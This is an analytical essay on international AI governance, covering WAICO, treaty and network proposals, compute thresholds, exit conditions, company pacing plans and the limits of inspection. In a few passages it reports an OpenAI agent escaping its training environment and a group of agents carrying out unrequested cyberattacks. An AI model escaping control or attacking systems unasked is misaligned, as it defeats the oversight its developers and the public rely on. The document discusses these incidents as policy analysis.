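The offer is attractive to countries with few computers and engineers, and Western governments have made nothing quite like it. SESEC compares the organisation to the Belt and Road, China's foreign infrastructure programme, and asks whether it will leave members a real choice or lead them to adopt Chinese standards. A country that trains its officials in Shanghai and builds its public services on Chinese models may find it costly to change suppliers later.

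### What the mapping studies found

Researchers have been mapping AI governance for several years. *Mapping global AI governance* (Schmitt, 2022) sorted initiatives by who was driving them and whether they took place inside existing institutions. In the largest study, Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg (2025) coded the features of more than a hundred institutions. They found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe, and only weak differences in what they do. Geith's earlier *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex* described the absence of any central regulator. A later chapter, *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026), compared the field with other cross-border issues and treated it as a regime complex, like the one for plant genes.

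The finding about weak differences is the most important of these, because people usually defend having many institutions by saying that each does something the others can't. But a count of institutions can't show how much any of them matters. In Geith and colleagues' data, an ethics declaration and a law with billion-euro fines would each count as one case.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, looked at fifteen prominent institutions and agreements in more detail and asked what each one stands for. They read its public documents and scored how strongly it stresses various principles, giving each a 0, 0.5 or 1. They then combined five of the scores:

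orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also rated how open membership is, from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for a body open to every country, and gave a point for each of five formal features: a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Institution or agreement | Orientation | Openness of membership | Formal features |
|---|---|---|---|
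| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO ethics recommendation | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Network of AI institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Western-led bodies had narrower membership and leaned toward rights and safety, while UN bodies were open to all and closer to the middle between those priorities and sovereignty and development. Only WAICO and the Chinese declaration that preceded it combined open membership with a strong lean toward sovereignty and development. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made closing the gap between rich and poor countries a central aim, but six of the other seven did.

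The index is flawed because it adds three scores and subtracts two, so a body that gave full weight to all five principles would get +1 and appear to lean toward China's side. It also treats development and safety as opposites, although a country may want both. Guey and colleagues scored the bodies themselves without formally checking whether other coders would agree, and they rated WAICO on what its founders said it would be. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, though the team published its scores so that others could challenge them.

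A month before the signing, they also predicted that WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries, that it would set no political test for entry, and that few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies that the OECD hosts. All three predictions have held up so far. SESEC's list of 37 members includes no OECD country, the agreement is open to any state, and only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are full members of both organisations. But the first two predictions mostly repeated what China had already announced, and the third nearly follows from the first. A harder test will be whether members ever adopt a position that China dislikes.

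### Many bodies, but are they a system?

Under Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren's 1961 test, these bodies are a system only if they take one another into account, and there is some evidence that they do.

Governments and international bodies have adjusted to one another most clearly in their definitions and rules. The EU and the Council of Europe based their legal definitions of an AI system on the OECD's, which makes it easier for a company to work out which laws apply to it. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became a requirement in the EU's code of practice, and then in a 2025 California law. American and Singaporean officials have published tables showing how their separate guidelines match up. In 2024 the Global Partnership on AI merged its work with the OECD's because the two were doing much the same thing.

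Nearly all of this happened among countries that already cooperate closely, so it is less impressive than it looks. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that seven countries, the members of the G7, took part in all seven of the leading initiatives outside the UN, while 118 countries took part in none. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, also notes that few governments take part continuously. He adds that governments still make the decisions even in bodies that welcome companies and civil society. If the same few governments run the G7, the OECD and the network of institutes, these bodies are closer to several committees of one group than to independent centres.

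The American and Chinese groups cooperated more in 2024, when each country supported the other's resolution on AI in the General Assembly. Since then they have mostly responded to each other by competing. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. That December the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals with less reliance on China. Kazakhstan is the only one of the 37 WAICO members on SESEC's list that has also joined Pax Silica.

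Competition can be healthy, and the 1961 article counted it as a form of adjustment, since an American city that ran its services badly could lose residents to a neighbouring one. Rival AI organisations give poorer countries some bargaining power because both sides want their support. But competition for members rewards whatever attracts governments, such as cheap computing and few conditions, and does not push either side to make its models safer.

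No court or council exists to hear disputes between these bodies. On McGinnis's scale, AI governance looks polycentric in parts of the rich world, but at best "proto-polycentric" between those parts and the rest of the world.

### Is the variety useful?

Supporters of the present arrangement make a strong practical argument that Washington and Beijing would not agree on a single organisation, so the alternative to many bodies may be none. Starting small also let some useful work begin quickly. The network of institutes ran its first joint test in the month it was founded, without a treaty. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp (2020), who compared central and scattered designs for AI governance, found that fragmentation has drawbacks but lets competing forums experiment and adapt.

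A second argument is that countries need different rules. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (2025) describes a study of 327 documents from four forums: APEC, ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The researchers found that governments pursued similar aims by different means. Asia-Pacific countries let companies test systems under supervision, for example, while the African Union pressed for data that represents Africans properly. African and Southeast Asian governments wanted more domestic control over data, while APEC and the G20 promoted its free movement across borders.

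The researchers' conclusion that different tools can achieve equivalent results goes further than their evidence. They relied on policy documents and press releases, which show what governments intend, and did not measure whether any system became safer or fairer. Rules that differ from place to place also make most sense for harms that stay local, such as a biased hiring tool. A cyberattack or an engineered disease would not stay in the country whose rules allowed it.

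Duplication also causes problems. A small foreign ministry may have one official for all digital policy, who cannot follow the Dialogue, the summits, WAICO and several standards committees at once, while large companies can. The Council on Foreign Relations describes UN agencies that fight over mandates and lobby governments for roles as donations shrink. Overlap also encourages forum shopping. A government that dislikes discussing human rights can put its effort into WAICO, and one that dislikes discussing limits on developers can favor a network devoted to measurement.

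The more serious objection is that these bodies, despite their number, leave the same gaps. No international body has a right to inspect a frontier developer, and none tests American and Chinese models together before release. The EU's law exempts systems used only for military purposes, the Council of Europe's convention exempts defence, and the first Dialogue produced no agreement on where to discuss military systems. Developers have no duty to report a serious accident to anyone outside the countries whose laws require it.

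Merging these organisations would not close the gaps by itself, because governments have withheld those powers from all of them. Having a variety of bodies does little harm and some good for shared definitions, training and research. It is a poor defence against a weakest-link problem, because one careless developer can decline the tests, skip the questionnaire and stay out of Europe.

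## Treaty, network and company proposals for advanced AI

Some researchers want to control frontier AI more tightly through a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban the most advanced systems. Others would rather strengthen the existing mix of institutions. Since September 2026, the leaders of two American developers have also proposed that companies slow down together.

### One central body or many

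In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it in the G7, so negotiations moved to the OECD and led to the Global Partnership on AI. While those talks were under way, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examined what the history of other institutions suggested about governing AI through a single body.

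A central body gains authority. World Trade Organization rules have so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. No comparable body oversees environmental agreements, and for years the ozone treaty encouraged the use of HFCs even though they are powerful greenhouse gases. A single body also costs less to run and is easier to follow, because it needs one team of AI experts instead of several, and small governments and charities have fewer meetings to attend.

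But central bodies take longer to build. In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent tariff cut, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. The comparison is a little unfair, because the later round also covered services, farming and patents. Still, Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be slow, because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments.

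A central body can also be fragile. Lobbyists have only one institution to win over, and its failure may discredit later attempts. A system of many bodies fails completely only if they all fail at once. But spreading authority out gives little protection against lobbying, since a large company can send lobbyists to every forum.

The hardest choice is between strict rules and nearly universal membership, because a body can usually have only one. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement to bring in the United States. The ozone treaty eventually achieved both by starting with modest cuts and adding stricter rules and more members over several years, but there may not be enough time to do the same for AI.

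Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could help but a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommended watching whether the existing bodies contradicted one another, worked together and filled gaps. Six years later, there is some cooperation, but the gaps that matter most for frontier AI remain.

### An atomic agency for AI

The best-known proposal for a central body is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *Governance of superintelligence*, an OpenAI post from May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence, by which they meant AI far more capable than people. The authority could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies deploy their systems, but it would leave less capable AI alone. They also wanted people around the world to set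 the limits democratically, but admitted that they did not know how to arrange this.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea, but many researchers did not. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argue that nuclear safeguards worked because both superpowers wanted to limit the spread of weapons, and countries that wanted peaceful nuclear technology had to accept their strict conditions because there was no other supplier. This exaggerates the superpowers' control, since France, which had not joined the treaty, was selling nuclear plants in the 1970s. But their contrast with AI is fair, because a country that dislikes American conditions can turn to China.

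An AI agency that relied on the UN Security Council to impose penalties, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, could report a breach by an American or Chinese company, but either government could veto any response.

### Building on existing networks

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) propose a "network of networks" instead of a central regulator, which they consider premature. Different bodies would take on the tasks they do best, and the others could carry on if one stalled. They model this on the internet, which has many routes for data and no central governing body.

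Their main example begins in 2023, when the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers. These commitments became the basis for the G7's code of conduct later that year. Another 49 governments joined a group that supports the code, and the OECD's reporting scheme followed. Negotiating a treaty would almost certainly have taken longer. But every step was voluntary, so the example doesn't show how unwilling governments or companies would behave.

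The comparison with the internet has a similar weakness. Networks adopt the internet's core protocols because doing so connects them to other networks, but an AI developer may gain a lead over its rivals by skipping an expensive safety test. Having several forums helps if one of them fails, but not if a developer ignores them all. The proposal would also suit large companies that prefer voluntary rules. The Brookings Institution, which published the proposal, receives money from Meta and Microsoft and says that donations do not influence its findings.

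Klein and Patrick also expect many institutions, but they worry more about gaps and forum shopping. They divide the work into building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI and protecting collective security. Every country could take part in some of this work, while smaller groups could adopt stricter rules and treat any UN standard as a minimum.

Their most forceful idea is to copy FATF, the body that fights money laundering. A club of like-minded countries would rate other countries' AI rules, which would discourage companies from investing where the ratings were low. FATF's grey list, which names countries with weak controls, did get many governments to change their laws. But ratings would put the most pressure on small countries that depend on foreign investment, and few of those have a frontier developer. FATF never grey-listed the United States, and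 an AI club would probably find it just as hard to give the United States a low rating.

### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

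The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states. Any country could join the agreement itself, but a small council could change the rules faster. The main limit applies to training, the process in which a model learns from data, and counts the computing operations it takes:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
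| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's stricter duties begin. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and would exceed the ban's threshold. People could still use existing models.

Governments would also have to know where the chips are. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, sixteen would need roughly two years to reach the prohibited level:

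10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 6 × 10⁷ seconds

They could reach 10²² in about a week, so the rule would hinder large secret projects much more than small ones. Intelligence agencies and police would search for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new chips through the few companies that make them.

Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence, because better methods let developers do more with less computing. They accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then reach it without approval. A single invention can also produce about two years of progress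 at once. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold.

Countries that broke the rules or stayed out could face sanctions, visa bans and a loss of access to chips. If that failed, members could take further steps, which Scher and colleagues describe only vaguely, to disrupt the work. Using force would be risky. The attacks on Iran's nuclear sites ended inspectors' access to them, and an attack on a suspected AI project could leave governments knowing less about it.

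The plan has nearly everything that helped older treaties succeed, including penalties, outside inspection and rules that members can change quickly. But no powerful government wants it, as Scher and colleagues admit. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

Whether a government should want the plan depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. The plan would give up some useful AI, end the American lead and give states more power to monitor computing and researchers. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify this, and that superintelligence would otherwise concentrate far more power in a few people's hands. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most gave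 a lower figure, but 38 percent is a large share for people judging their own field.

### When would the limits end?

Governments may be more willing to accept limits if they know how the limits could end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined older agreements on weapons, warships and the environment. None specified conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly covered members that wanted to leave early.

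Finke imagines that NATO members and China have agreed to limit the computing power used to train AI, and compares possible conditions for raising that limit. The conditions are compared on accuracy (how well they show that the risks have fallen) and sovereignty (how much freedom governments keep).

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
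| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

These grades are one researcher's judgement, but they show how difficult it is to decide when to relax the limit. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may be no safer by then. Progress in safety would be a better reason to relax the limit, but experts disagree about how to measure it.

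Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A government that wanted the limits to end would have a reason to reject whatever the organisation proposed.

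A computing limit would also weaken over those five years if research continued. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling to a third each year, a model trained at the limit would by the end be as capable as one that would have needed 243 times as much (3⁵) at the start.

Members could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. That would avoid an exit like North Korea's from the nuclear treaty, but some governments might refuse to join an agreement they could never leave.

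### Companies that want to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the improvement of their models. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that a large group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who would work inside each company with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei does not want to halt development, but thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

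OpenAI made its own proposal in November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits across the industry, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman then proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

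OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Researchers calculate it from the model's average prediction error, or loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to collaborate on shared measures but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit on it would push them to do more reinforcement learning. A tonne of CFCs was a better unit for a treaty because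 making fewer tonnes protected the ozone layer.

OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost". The pause suggests that a company will sometimes hold back on its own. That competitive disadvantage helps explain why OpenAI wants its rivals to accept the same limits.

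In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition could cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic was leading the race at the time, and a general slowdown could help whichever company was ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts Amodei's hope that a responsible leader will inspire its competitors. He thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are far too weak, and that its efforts to stay ahead encourage others to race.

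In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law rather than relying on companies' goodwill alone. The law would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly AI can improve itself, and slow development at the frontier.

A law would also help with competition rules, which can forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop products. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

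A public call for everyone to slow down falls short of a deal. The shared limits that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing would be closer to one, so the suit gives their lawyers a reason to be cautious.

### Few suppliers, many copies

AI resembles the ozone and nuclear cases in that a few suppliers control something everyone else needs. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. Investment is also concentrated. Kerry and colleagues cite an estimate of $763 billion in total American investment in AI, compared with $97 billion in China.

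AI companies' motives are very different from those of the companies in the ozone case. DuPont could profit from CFC substitutes once regulation created a market for them, but a frontier developer has no safer product that would earn as much as a more capable model. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been telling people its potential market is worth $30 trillion, which is a strong reason not to stop.

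Nuclear suppliers resemble chip makers more than AI developers. A trained model is a file, and some developers publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, from China, was about three months behind the best closed models in early December. Cutting off a country's access to the leading American models would therefore be a weak penalty, because it would set the country back only months.

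Withholding chips would hurt more than withholding models, because chips are much harder to copy. But as computing needs fall, a country can do more with the chips it already has. If the trend continued for long enough, ordinary computers could train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Suppliers therefore probably have the most leverage now, which favours acting early if governments are going to act at all.

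### What inspectors could see

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Detecting one is much easier than telling from outside whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access at first, and later relying partly on tamper-resistant devices in the chips. Such devices are still at an early stage, and they would not help with chips that inspectors had never found.

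Secret research would be even harder to detect. Scher and colleagues expect interviews and whistleblowers to help, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. This suggests that a determined government can keep many people quiet, although the comparison is imperfect because the Soviet programme faced no inspectors.

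Embedded evaluators could see much more inside companies that admit them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but unlike those supervisors, who have legal powers, AI evaluators depend on an invitation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that they track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

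*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, was an early but partial test of this approach. It described how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had extensive access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

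That is a real danger, and METR was free to disclose that the removals had happened. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, and a rival government would probably want to see more. Nuclear inspectors also protect commercial secrets, but they answer to an agency in which the rival governments are members.

### Rivals and the weakest link

Rivalry between the United States and China does not rule out a treaty, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. But neither had to give up its own weapons. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would be more demanding for the leading countries, because they would have to accept limits on themselves as well as on everyone else.

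The two superpowers later limited their own arsenals, with detailed inspections, but only after both had built thousands of weapons and each could count the other's missiles. AI developers cannot be sure how close anyone is to superintelligence, and a developer that believes it is ahead has the least reason to stop.

Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while continuing to deny it advanced chips. China may see this much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to make an American lead permanent. Amodei's November essay also welcomes a more modest step already under way, White House plans for a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline needs little trust and does not require either side to slow down.

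A deal between the two leading countries, the United States and China, would still leave others free to continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause might last a couple of years before someone elsewhere did. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that even a successful two-country deal would mostly delay development unless other countries joined.

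Networks have the opposite problem. They can include many countries but cannot make an unwilling developer take precautions. They are more useful when developers are careless because they lack skill or money. A shared test and trained staff can improve safety at a developer that wants help, much as free software helps small DNA suppliers screen orders.

### An illustration: testing before release

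The following illustration is hypothetical. Suppose governments want a rule that nobody may release a model above a set level of capability until an independent laboratory has tested it for dangerous abilities. They could adopt it in three ways:

| | Treaty | Regulators' network | Multi-stakeholder standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Governments, advised by an expert panel | National AI institutes and regulators | Developers, testers, researchers and civil society |
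| Who joins | States that ratify it | Agencies that the members admit | Any company that chooses to |
| How others find a breach | Inspections, chip records and whistleblowers | Checks by home regulators, with peer review | Audits and complaints |
| What follows a breach | Trade penalties, including loss of chips | Fines under national law | Loss of a certificate |
| How fast it can change | Years to start, then months if members allow adjustments | Months to agree, often years to become law | Months to revise, but companies may ignore the new version |

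Suppose a company in a country outside all three arrangements trains a powerful model and plans to publish its weights without a test. Under the treaty, members might notice its large chip purchases and threaten to cut off the supply. The threat would work only if the main suppliers had joined the treaty and acted before the company published. After that, penalties might deter the next company, but the model would already be on thousands of computers.

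The network's members could keep the company out of their markets. That would matter to a company that wanted customers in Europe or the United States, just as access to New York and London mattered to Japanese banks, but much less to one that was giving its model away. If there were only a voluntary standard, cautious customers could avoid the uncertified model, but criminals would not be deterred from using it.

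A developer inside the system could cheat less noticeably by claiming its model was just below the capability limit. All three versions therefore need a reliable way to measure capability, and Kaplan's objections to perplexity show how hard that is. A limit based on computing power would be easier to check but become outdated as methods improved. Testing every model that might be close to the limit would be safer but cost more and delay harmless products.

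Next, suppose that researchers discover a dangerous ability that the official test misses. A standards body could add a test for it within months, and some developers would adopt the new test at once. A network could agree almost as quickly, but members whose laws specified the old test would have to amend those laws. Amodei (2026) warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US Congress may take several years to act, and that AI can change beyond recognition in that time. A treaty with an adjustment clause like the ozone treaty's could bind every member six months after notice. Without such a clause, members might have to ratify each change, which can take years. The Kyoto Protocol took effect more than seven years after governments adopted it.

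A test before release would also come too late for some dangers. The agent that led OpenAI to pause its work escaped during training. A company could use a powerful model privately for months to build a better one, which is one of the developments that worry Amodei most. To cover these cases, testing would have to begin during training, and the testers would need continuing access to the company.
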